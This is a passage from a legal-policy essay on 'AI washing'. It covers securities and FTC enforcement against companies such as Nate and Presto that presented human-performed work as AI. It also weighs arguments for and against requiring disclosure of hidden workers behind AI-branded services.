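
Unlike Section 5 of the FTC Act, securities law usually requires some fault, and how much depends on the provision. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 prohibits obtaining money in a sale of securities through a material misstatement or half-truth, and negligence is enough to violate it. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers much the same statements but requires knowledge or recklessness, which lawyers call "scienter".

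Suppose the founder of the drive-through company tells investors that 95 orders in 100 need no human help. If the founder got the figure from the sales team without asking how it was counted, that is probably negligence. If engineers had warned that the figure left out the remote workers, and the founder used it anyway without checking, it looks like recklessness. If the founder had seen the true figure of 25 in 100, the founder lied knowingly.

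Criminal fraud is harder to prove. Prosecutors must show an intent to defraud, although courts have sometimes accepted recklessness about the truth as evidence of that intent. Prosecutors must also convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, while the SEC only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

| Law | State of mind required | Standard of proof | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
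| FTC Act, Section 5 | None | More likely than not | FTC |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | More likely than not | SEC |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(1) | Knowledge or recklessness | More likely than not | SEC |
| Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness | More likely than not | SEC and investors |
| Criminal securities fraud and wire fraud | Intent to deceive | Beyond reasonable doubt | Justice Department |

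The negligence standard mostly benefits the SEC, since courts generally don't let private investors sue under Section 17(a). Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must give detailed grounds for alleging scienter before they can demand the company's documents. In April 2026 a New Jersey judge dismissed a shareholder suit over a data engineering company's AI claims, partly because it lacked this detail, as Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026).

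### The cases before Nate

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), the SEC found that neither firm had the AI capabilities it advertised, and that neither had proper procedures for catching such misstatements. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

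The SEC charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act, which protects an adviser's clients. Those clients were also the customers for the supposed AI, so the cases resemble the FTC's consumer cases more than disputes over startup funding.

In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, an AI hiring startup, with fraud. The SEC's leadership at the time called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords", which suggests AI was not the main issue.

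Kubient, an advertising-technology company, went public partly by promoting KAI, software that it said used AI to detect fake views of online ads. It claimed in its offering documents that KAI prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analyzed no actual data to support this. The former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. This seems to be the clearest example of a false claim about AI performance contributing to a prison term, although the claim was only part of the case, and prosecutors described the scheme as accounting fraud.

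An "AI company" can also commit fraud that has little to do with AI. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a ten-count indictment against two former executives of iLearningEngines, which marketed an AI platform for business training. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the indictment as concerning statements about the company's financial condition. Like the FTC's cases over money-making schemes, this case increases the number of AI prosecutions but does not clarify what a company may say about its AI.

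### The allegations about Nate

The case of Nate, a shopping app, concerns whether software or people completed its users' purchases. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 to spare online shoppers from checking out. A user buying sneakers would tap "buy", and the app was meant to choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order on the retailer's website. On April 9, 2025, the SEC sued Saniger and federal prosecutors in Manhattan indicted him. He has pleaded not guilty, and what follows is the government's account, which no court has tested.

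According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger began looking for seed investors in spring 2019. His pitch deck described Nate as "a digital assistant able to transact online without human intervention". He told one venture fund that neural networks processed the purchases and that an average order took ten seconds. The SEC alleges that the company had no working AI model for the app and that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

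An employee of a fund considering an investment asked what the "failure rate today" was, counting any order in which a person had to step in as a failure. Saniger replied on about February 28, 2020, that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and that it was above 99% for the company's target audiences and the sites they used most. He qualified the first figure by telling the employee to look at "the automation piece only" and to assume a user base representative of the whole world. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. Within five weeks of his reply, this fund and another had each invested $4 million.

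Nate launched publicly in July 2020 and raised about $34 million more in a second round that closed in June 2021. In the new pitch deck, the company stated that its neural networks "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". On June 11, 2021, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month, Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

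Investors tried the product, but the SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. A successful test purchase therefore didn't show whether the app or a worker had completed it. To learn how the app worked, an investor would have needed to see its internal records.

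In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger also kept most of Nate's employees from seeing those records by restricting access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, and that he justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". It says the Philippine call center had hundreds of contractors. Nate later also used a second center in Romania, according to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the government's allegations.

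In fall 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger allegedly told his engineers to build bots, simple programs that follow fixed steps on the websites they are set up for. Nate then used bots alongside the human workers. Saniger had earlier dismissed competitors' "dumb bots" and assured an investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots". According to his earlier seed pitch deck, bots crash whenever a merchant adds a product or permanently changes a page.

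In June 2022, the technology news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Saniger allegedly still claimed that people completed purchases only in "edge cases". He could not close another funding round, and the company dissolved in January 2023. Investors lost nearly all of their investment.

### The likely defenses

Saniger could argue that he honestly believed the AI would soon work, which could defeat the criminal charges because they require intent. Prosecutors acknowledge that he acquired AI from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, which someone who only meant to defraud investors might not have done. But his alleged statements were mostly about the present. The investor asked about the failure rate "today", and expecting the AI to work later would not have kept Saniger from knowing how it performed at the time. The SEC alleges that engineering leads repeatedly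 told Saniger they had no working AI.

The same defense could win Saniger an acquittal in the criminal trial but still fail against the SEC's claim under Section 17(a)(2). Even if the court accepts that he sincerely misunderstood his company's figures, it could find that a reasonable chief executive would have checked them before quoting them to investors.

He might use his qualifiers to make a more technical argument, that 93% to 97% was an estimate of how often the automation would succeed on a representative mix of websites, not a count of orders completed without people. Companies do measure components separately, and an automation rate depends on what they count. But the investor had asked specifically about human involvement, so an answer about something else would be a half-truth at best. The assumption about the whole world's shoppers also did not apply to the figure above 99%, which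 concerned the company's own target audiences.

The government's evidence about the rate also has a gap. The Slack message came more than fifteen months after the email, so it does not prove what the rate was in February 2020. For the seed round, the SEC will need the engineers' testimony or older records. The complaint is inconsistent about how many orders people handled during the second round. It alleges in one place that "few if any" went through without manual work and elsewhere only that "most" needed it. A defense lawyer would probably raise this, but it matters less here because neither version comes close to the success rates Saniger gave.

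The restricted dashboard is weaker evidence than it first appears, because startups often hide embarrassing numbers from their staff and an automation rate might be useful to a competitor. But it is harder to explain why a founder would hide the figure from employees while giving investors a very different one. If prosecutors can prove he did both, that is good evidence that he knew the true rate.

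Saniger may argue that professional investors could protect themselves, or that they cared about growth rather than who filled in the forms. The government has fairly good answers to both arguments. Unlike private investors suing for losses, it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement. The fund also asked about human involvement, which suggests that the answer mattered to it.

The bots raise the old problem of how to define AI. From late 2021, some orders went through without human help, and Saniger could argue that this was the kind of automation he had promised. That argument is awkward because he had told investors that bots were inferior to what he was selling. In any case, the bots came into use after the second round closed, so they can't make his earlier statements true.

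Saniger could also argue that the SEC sued too late. The agency generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and it sued more than five years after the email of February 2020. But Saniger had signed an agreement that paused that period for two weeks. With the pause, the first seed investment, on March 27, 2020, falls within the limit by about a day. The argument might reduce what he owes for the seed round, but it doesn't affect the much larger second round, and the SEC has more than five years to recover the profits of a knowing fraud.

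### How much a trial would settle

Quinn Emanuel called the Saniger case the first AI-disclosure matter heading toward trial rather than settlement. The defendants in earlier cases settled or pleaded guilty, so no judge or jury had to decide where exaggeration about AI becomes fraud. A trial would partly answer the objection that the government has never had to prove an AI-washing case.

Whether it would be the first depends on how much weight one gives to the word "AI". *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on August 24, 2026, after a ten-day trial, a federal jury in California convicted Japheth Dillman, a founder of the cryptocurrency firm Block Bits, of wire fraud and conspiracy. Dillman had told investors that the firm's automatic trading platform was running when it was not, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block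 Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. His claim closely resembles the one about Nate, except that it concerned trading rather than shopping.

Dillman's lawyer argued that his client was not trying to cheat anyone and called the main cooperating witness, Dillman's co-founder, "a stone cold liar" (Law360's *Crypto Co. Founder's Atty Tells Jury Biz Partner Lied, Not Him*). The jury still convicted Dillman. Saniger's lawyers might similarly accuse former Nate engineers of lying, but they would also have to explain Saniger's own email and the Slack message.

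Before then, juries had already convicted founders over technology that didn't work. In 2022, a jury found Elizabeth Holmes guilty of defrauding investors in Theranos, which had secretly run most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines. Trevor Milton was convicted of defrauding investors the same year. His company, Nikola, had filmed a truck prototype rolling down a slope as if it were driving. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025. Such a claim would probably still be illegal if a company were secretly using people to do the work instead of machines.

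A verdict on Saniger may therefore settle fewer legal questions than lawyers hope. Juries don't give reasons, so the judge's written rulings and jury instructions would probably be more useful to other companies. The alleged facts are also extreme. Convicting a founder whose automation rate was near zero would do little to clarify the law for one who claims 95% and can prove 60%, or who says "AI-powered" and gives no number. An acquittal might depend on what Saniger personally believed and leave the law unchanged.

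Saniger lives in Spain. In July 2025, *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025) described both actions as dormant because the SEC had not managed to serve him with its complaint. He later waived extradition. His not-guilty plea became public in December 2025, along with a $250,000 bond that lets him stay in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). The criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reporting on what either side filed, whether the conference took place or whether the judge has set a trial date.

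### What the SEC is looking for now

David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters on October 30 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. His "principal concern" was whether people were making "accurate disclosures about material information", and where they were not, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The interview took place during a fall in technology stocks and concerned a possible AI bubble, partly fed by circular deals among AI companies. That concern is broader than AI washing, and accurate product descriptions would not resolve it.

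Woodcock has also named two kinds of AI-related fraud that SEC lawyers look for, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. One is using AI to dupe people on social media. The other, more relevant to hidden workers, is a company's failure to disclose its use of AI properly.

In February 2025, the SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit whose responsibilities include fraud involving AI, and Law360 (2026) reported that the unit was checking whether companies describe their AI accurately. But the enforcement division as a whole has lost hundreds of employees in two years (Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*). The SEC (2026) reports that it filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, of which 235 were standalone cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes this as a continued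 decline but warns companies not to assume that their risk has fallen. Two-thirds of the standalone cases included charges against at least one individual.

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. Its staff said in June 2024 that existing requirements could cover AI and that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. Neither statement is binding, as EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) points out. For now, the SEC, like the FTC, punishes false statements and leaves companies to decide how much to volunteer.

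### Whether investor law leaves users out

Nate told its customers the same story it told investors (Morris, 2025), but customers gain nothing from the charges against Saniger. The SEC seeks injunctions, civil penalties, the return of his profits and a ban on him serving as an officer or director of a public company (SEC, 2025). Prosecutors want him to forfeit the proceeds. Critics can fairly say that these cases protect venture capitalists, who could have hired an engineer to check, and ignore the people who used the app.

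One reply is that investors lost tens of millions of dollars, while most users presumably got their sneakers. It seems reasonable to impose the heaviest penalties where the losses are largest, and a founder who fears prison for false claims in a pitch deck will probably also be more careful about claims to users in the app store.

But users had an interest in their privacy as well as in the price of their sneakers. They gave the app their billing and shipping details believing that software would enter them. Contractors typing in an order by hand would presumably have seen at least a name, an address and what the person was buying. Some users might never have signed up had they known this, though others would not have minded. Consumer protection law could in principle deal with this, but by the time the government charged Saniger, Nate had been out of business for more than two years and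 had no practices left to correct or money to refund.

Investor law also does little to compensate investors for their losses. The return of profits is limited to what the wrongdoer gained. The largest personal gain the SEC identifies is Saniger's $3 million share sale, while Nate raised more than $42 million.

The more serious problem is that liability under securities law depends on what investors are told. A startup could show its funders an accurate dashboard under a confidentiality agreement, explain that people in a call center do most of the work, and raise money on a plan to automate it later. Its investors would have no grounds for complaint, even if its app told every user that AI did everything. Listed companies such as Presto at least have to make their disclosures publicly, where customers can read them. A company that has never sold shares to outsiders doesn't have to worry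 about securities fraud.

Consumer law probably covers an express claim to users like "no human involved", as defenders of ordinary law would argue. But if the app says only that it buys things quickly, the user is in a much weaker position than the investor was. The venture fund could ask Saniger directly how often a person had to get involved, and it had a fraud claim if he lied. App users can rarely ask anyone that question, so whether they learn about the workers depends on what the company chooses to tell them.

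## The case for a specific duty to disclose the people behind an AI service

A company that doesn't tell users about its workers may be acting legally, because silence counts as deception only if it makes something else the company conveyed misleading. People who favor a specific duty to disclose object that this rule rewards careful wording. For example, if two drive-through vendors use identical call centers, the one that advertises "smart ordering" may avoid the liability that the other faces for advertising "no human involved", even though it tells its customers less.

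Some scholars already treat this kind of silence as misconduct. In a typology of AI washing, Elsayed lists "not disclosing manual review of outputs" separately from false claims that a service is autonomous. US law is narrower, and the FTC can lose if it has no evidence of what buyers assumed, as the Alaska craft case showed. A disclosure duty would remove the need for that evidence in each case, because a legislature or agency would decide once that buyers need the information, as the FTC did for home insulation.

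### Laws that make machines identify themselves

Lawmakers have imposed this kind of duty when a machine might pass for a person. The transparency obligations in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026 (Morgan Lewis's *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). An amending regulation that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but kept that date (COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The main exception was for generative systems already in use, whose providers had until December 2, 2026 to start marking synthetic content (FEDIL's *AI Act update*).

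Article 50 requires a provider whose AI system talks to people to make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* lists the other subjects the article covers: synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorization. None of these rules requires a company to disclose that a person is behind an apparent machine. In one situation, human involvement even removes a duty to disclose, because a publisher of AI-generated text on a matter of public interest need not label it if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

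US state laws are similar. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI if a customer asks. Maine requires a notice when a reasonable consumer could mistake a chatbot for a person.

It makes sense for disclosure laws to start with machines, because one company can run a million persuasive chatbots but couldn't hide a million typists for long. Still, these laws can make people more likely to assume that no human is involved when one is. If a drive-through speaker announces "You are talking to an AI system", the statement is true of the voice, but it also makes the driver more confident that nobody is listening.

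The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced that July, is the U.S. federal proposal that comes closest to filling the gap. A business would have to tell consumers at the start of a customer service communication if it was using AI, and each employee or agent "participating in the communication" would have to disclose their physical location. The consumer could then ask for a transfer to a person in the United States. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that some industry analysts think it would cause more problems than it solves.

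A typist who listens in on an order is arguably participating in the communication, so the bill might incidentally expose some hidden workers. But it requires no disclosure of location if everyone taking part is in the United States, so a vendor could move its typists from Manila to Ohio and keep hiding them. The bill also protects only consumers, not the restaurant chain that pays for the service.

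### Privacy

People seem to tell machines things that they would keep from other people. In *It's only a computer* (2014), the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants answer personal questions from an on-screen interviewer. Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. A user who wrongly believes that no person is listening may therefore reveal more than they would have chosen to, which is a harm even if the service works perfectly and the workers are discreet.

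Expensify, which makes software for filing business expenses, promoted a feature called SmartScan for reading receipts, but in 2017 it admitted that people had transcribed at least some of them. Scans had appeared on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Rochelle LaPlante, a Mechanical Turk worker who campaigned for gig workers, wrote publicly about seeing a stranger's Uber receipt with the passenger's full name and pickup and drop-off addresses. She called such practices dishonest in Olivia Solon's Guardian article *The rise of 'pseudo-AI'* (2018), which recounts the episode.

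Existing law sometimes covers a company's failure to disclose that people view its customers' data. In 2023 the FTC charged Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, partly with failing to adequately tell customers that people reviewed their private videos, including to train algorithms. Ring settled, so no court decided how far that theory extends. It may not extend to taxi receipts, which are much less sensitive than bedroom video.

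The main objection to a broader duty is that nearly all software has people behind it. Engineers read error logs, and support staff open customers' accounts to fix problems. If every software company had to disclose this work, every app would carry the same notice and users would learn nothing from it.

This objection succeeds against a universal notice, but not against a duty limited to people who routinely see customers' private material as part of delivering the service. That duty would cover Expensify's transcribers but not an engineer who opens one receipt to find out why the app crashed. Most users could guess that the engineer exists, but few would guess that an app advertised as automatically reading receipts sends them to strangers.

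### Safety

Official evidence about hidden workers is most extensive for driverless cars, largely because of Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. In February 2026 he asked seven companies about the remote workers who help their vehicles in difficult situations. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to say how often these workers step in. Half of Waymo's remote assistants were overseas, and Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers could drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

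Waymo's chief safety officer defended the company's use of remote assistants to senators, saying, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles" (SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*).

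Advice alone can cause an illegal maneuver, as an incident in Austin, Texas, showed in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Nobody was hit. Human drivers also passed the bus, and six vehicles did so in all.

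Markey's report treats overseas staffing as a serious risk and uses this incident to ask whether the assistant had a US driver's license. But the NTSB places this assistant in Novi, Michigan, so a rule about location would not have prevented the error. A notice to passengers would not have prevented it either, because they can't judge whether a remote worker has misread a bus. Regulators are the ones who could use information about remote assistance, and they need to know how often cars request help, what the requests are and how often the answers are wrong.

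Published figures suggest that Waymo needs less human help than its critics imply. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on driverless cars, reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000. If every car were on the road and every assistant constantly busy, each car would get an average of at most 1.4 minutes of human attention an hour. The committee didn't know how many cars run at once, but if a third of them did, the limit would be about four minutes. Either way, Waymo's cars get far less human help than Nate's service, where people allegedly placed virtually every order. But minutes are a poor measure of safety, because the help comes in situations the car's software may not handle correctly, where a single word can matter, as it did in Austin.

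California nearly required companies to publish better figures. The version of SB 1246 that the committee analyzed in June 2026 would have made them report each month how many times manual control was necessary or remote workers exercised control, and state agencies would have posted the totals online. The governor signed a revised bill on September 30. The official summary of the final text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), describes quarterly data on emergencies, crashes, obstructions and the response times of technicians sent to the scene, but doesn't mention a count of remote interventions. The law takes effect in July 2028.

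The committee had called much of the proposed reporting redundant because existing rules require companies to report failures of the driving system, which would ultimately call for manual control. That reasoning doesn't cover remote advice, since a car that pauses, requests advice and drives on has not obviously failed. The draft had a similar weakness. It counted occasions when workers exercised "control", and Waymo could have truthfully reported that its advisers never do, so a useful rule would have to count requests for help.

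Even an accurate count of interventions would be hard to interpret. The committee cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervising as few as three vehicles tended to mistake normal driving for trouble and take over unnecessarily. More interventions may therefore reflect more staff per vehicle rather than worse software. This seems a good reason to send the figures to an agency that can ask follow-up questions, rather than display them on the taxi.

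Senator Markey had already introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require reports of miles traveled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). After the investigation, his office promised another bill that would include reporting requirements for remote assistance.

### Price and reliability for business buyers

A business that buys an AI-branded service often counts on its price lasting. Suppose that software costs a drive-through vendor 10 cents an order, and that a typist adds 60 cents whenever one is needed. If typists handle 70 orders in 100, the average order costs the vendor 52 cents. If they handle 5, it costs 13 cents. A vendor that charges 30 cents loses 22 cents an order in the first case, presumably covering the loss with its investors' money, and makes 17 cents in the second. The restaurant chain pays the same today in both cases, but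 in the first, the vendor cannot keep charging that price once its funding ends.

Presto, which sold drive-through ordering systems to restaurant chains, came close to this example. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had told the public its product eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. The order concerned what Presto told investors and gave the restaurants no remedy.

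The FTC protects business buyers from false claims, as in its cases against Air AI and the suppliers behind Cox Media Group's service. But DLA Piper (2026) explains that the charge against suppliers traditionally applies when they give sellers deceptive marketing material to pass on. If a vendor's brochure omits its workers but is otherwise accurate, the vendor has probably given the restaurant chain nothing deceptive.

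Hidden workers also affect how a service fails. On December 20, 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the Assembly committee. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo said that a surge of confirmation requests from its cars had created a backlog. Software can often handle such a surge if the company rents more computers, but a fixed number of people can't. A restaurant chain that knew about its vendor's typists would want to ask what happens on the busiest night of the year, or when a typhoon closes the call center.

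The objection that businesses can look after themselves seems right for large buyers. A national chain can demand the automation rate before signing, and it has a fraud claim if the vendor lies. The objection is less convincing for the owner of two sandwich shops who signs up on a website and may not know there is anything to ask.

A more serious objection is that disclosure could discourage useful human checking. Suppose one vendor's staff correct mistakes in orders before they reach the kitchen, while a competitor fires its own staff and lets the mistakes through. If both must publish an automation rate, the competitor looks more advanced, although its customers get the wrong food. The effect could be worse in medicine or law, where a human check may matter more than anything else in the product.

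The danger comes mainly from publishing the automation rate on its own. A buyer who also sees the error rate can tell the two vendors apart. Vendors can also present human checking as a benefit, as many already do. Disclosure would most hurt vendors whose advertising depends on buyers not knowing that people are involved.

### Recognition of the workers

Researchers who study the labor behind automation care about secrecy for a different reason. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) describes people who do small tasks that customers attribute to software. In one example, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard and no longer matches his photograph on file. A worker in India compares it with a current picture and decides whether he can keep driving. Neither the driver nor the passenger knows about the worker. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli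 and Marion Coville, 2020) distinguishes people who prepare data for AI or check its output from those who impersonate it by doing its job.

In these accounts, hiding workers makes it easier to treat them badly. Customers can't ask how a company pays people they don't know exist, and workers can't easily take credit for work their employer attributes to a machine. LaPlante made a similar complaint to the Guardian, comparing the experience to being pushed behind a curtain.

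This is the weakest of the four grounds for a notice to customers. A line saying that people help run a service does not raise anyone's pay, and customers who read it may do nothing. It would probably help workers more to void any confidentiality agreement that stops them from saying what their job is. That would also help enforcement, because workers are often outsiders' only source of information about who does the work.

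The unions behind the current bills also want something other than recognition. The Service Employees International Union sponsored the California bill. The Communications Workers of America "strongly supports" the call-center bill because it protects American jobs, according to *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Gallego's office. Protecting US jobs is a legitimate aim, but it conflicts with the interests of many hidden workers. Under that bill, a call-center agent in the Philippines would have to disclose their location and then offer to transfer the customer to someone else.

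### Companies that hide their AI

Some companies have the opposite incentive, to keep customers from knowing that they use AI. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla extend that term to "deceptive denial", in which a company that uses AI denies it, plays it down or doesn't mention it. They suggest health insurance as an example, citing reports that UnitedHealth denied using AI in coverage decisions while buying companies known for predictive software. In their experiment, people judged a fictional insurer more harshly for falsely denying AI use than for honestly saying it used none.

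A false denial hardly needs a new law. If an insurer advertises that "a doctor reads every claim" and software rejects half of them unread, the insurer has made an express false statement about something patients care about. The proposal adds more when the company stays silent, but the universal-notice objection is also strongest there, because AI writes or edits so much ordinary office work that a duty to mention it would apply to almost every business. Article 50 and the state chatbot laws avoid this problem by covering only particular situations, mostly conversations and synthetic media, so they don't generally reach an insurer that uses AI in the back office.

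The comparison does suggest how to write a rule against deception. A ban on misrepresenting whether people or machines do the work would cover both the insurer and the drive-through vendor, without anyone having to decide which of them had engaged in AI washing.

### The narrowest rule that survives

A duty that answers these objections would apply only to AI-branded services. It would have two parts:

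- If people routinely see or hear customers' private material, the company must tell customers so before they hand it over.
- If people routinely complete or correct tasks before delivery, the company must tell business buyers, before they sign, what share of tasks this involves and how often the delivered result is wrong. The share must count everyone who steps in, whoever employs them.

The rule leaves out engineers, occasional technical support and people who label training data that did not come from customers. It need not define how much human work is too much, because business buyers get the figure and can decide for themselves. The notice's content and placement are separate problems. In the United States, any required statement must also satisfy the constitutional limits on compelled speech.

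Under this rule, Expensify would have had to warn its users, and Nate would have had to tell shoppers about its contractors. The drive-through vendor wouldn't have to tell drivers, since an order spoken into a loudspeaker isn't private, but it would have to tell the chain that people enter or correct 75% of orders. Driverless car companies should instead have to report requests for remote help to a safety regulator, because riders can't do much with the information.

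Much of this duty would overlap with the law of half-truths. The main practical gain is that the FTC would no longer have to prove that customers assumed no people were involved. If Congress treated a breach as a violation of an FTC rule, as the call-center bill does, the agency could also seek civil penalties for a first offense, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone.

A founder willing to deceive investors about a call center would probably ignore a disclosure rule too, and someone would still have to discover the call center. The rule is more likely to change the behavior of cautious companies that now say nothing because their lawyers say they don't have to disclose. Even then, the FTC would sometimes have to argue about whether "smart ordering" suggests that AI does the work, a kind of dispute the rule was supposed to avoid.

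## The case for restraint: innovation, free speech and honest exaggeration

If a disclosure rule mainly changes the behavior of cautious companies, those companies also bear most of its costs, because an honest founder will pay a lawyer to find out whether the rule applies. People who favor legal restraint worry mostly about such founders.

The most influential of them is the FTC's current chairman, who set out the position while in the agency's Republican minority. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that neither AI's critics nor its enthusiasts really understood its potential, and that this ignorance was "a reason to stay our hand". He attributed American commercial power partly to the country's tolerance of new industries. But he did not defend false advertising, and on the same day he supported the complaint against DoNotPay. He thought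 the law should treat people who lie with AI the same as people who lie with "quill and parchment".

Advocates of restraint would still hold a vendor liable for a plain lie. They disagree with the other two views about whether a company should be liable for other people's lies, what the government may force it to say, and how to treat a founder who oversells something he sincerely expects to finish.

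### The instruction to review FTC cases

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which President Trump had called for in a January executive order. The plan's instructions to the FTC, quoted in full in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), were to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure that they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The agency was also to review existing orders and settlements, and to try to loosen or cancel those that burdened innovation too heavily.

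The reach of the instruction depends almost entirely on "unduly", which the quoted passage does not define. Every order burdens the company that has to obey it. Workado's order took away its best sales line and made it keep detailed records of its tests, which a hostile reader of the plan could have called a burden on innovation. The FTC made the order final a month after the plan came out, and it has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. The instruction has therefore not stopped enforcement, although a company under investigation could reasonably have hoped it would.

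### The case against Rytr

The FTC set aside one order, against the writing assistant Rytr. Rytr offered 43 "use cases", including emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One of them, introduced in April 2021, wrote customer reviews. A user entered a product name or some keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, users could generate unlimited text.

The agency's complaint, which the Federal Register (2024) summarizes alongside the dissents, alleged that the drafts often contained specific details the user had never supplied. Anyone who posted such a draft unchanged would almost certainly be posting a false review. The complaint also alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, a number unlikely to reflect one shopper's honest opinions.

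The FTC charged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers and that offering the service was an unfair practice. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews. The vote was 3-2 along party lines, the only one in the FTC's September 2024 sweep that was not unanimous, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the agency to approve the settlement because it expected people to use the service to mass-produce misleading reviews.

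In his dissent, Ferguson pointed out that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr-generated review that anyone had posted, or accused Rytr of saying anything false. He traced the "means and instrumentalities" charge to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The company was liable because shoppers did not know the truth, even though the retailers who bought from it did. He argued that the FTC had since used the charge mostly against suppliers of false marketing material and against products with no real purpose except deception, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries.

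A review generator is different because a shopper can use it to draft an honest review. If the mere possibility of misuse were enough for liability, Ferguson argued, the FTC could also pursue the makers of pencils, printers and billboards. When a product has both honest and dishonest uses, he would hold the supplier liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer would use it to deceive.

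The other dissenter, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might see a sentence about shedding in the tool's draft, remember that their own dog had been shedding more, and write a more useful review. She also objected to using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change their behavior out of fear. On her account, settlements can deter lawful conduct even though they prove little about the law.

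### What the FTC rejected and what it kept

The outgoing majority made the Rytr order final in December 2024. On December 22, 2025, the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, set it aside with Rytr's consent.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they concluded that the complaint had never described a violation. They listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

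- It supplies deceptive marketing material that the customer passes on.
- It supplies a product that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners thought Rytr fitted none of them. The unfairness charge failed because the law requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, and the complaint contained no facts about injury. It only asserted that the tool had no significant legitimate use.

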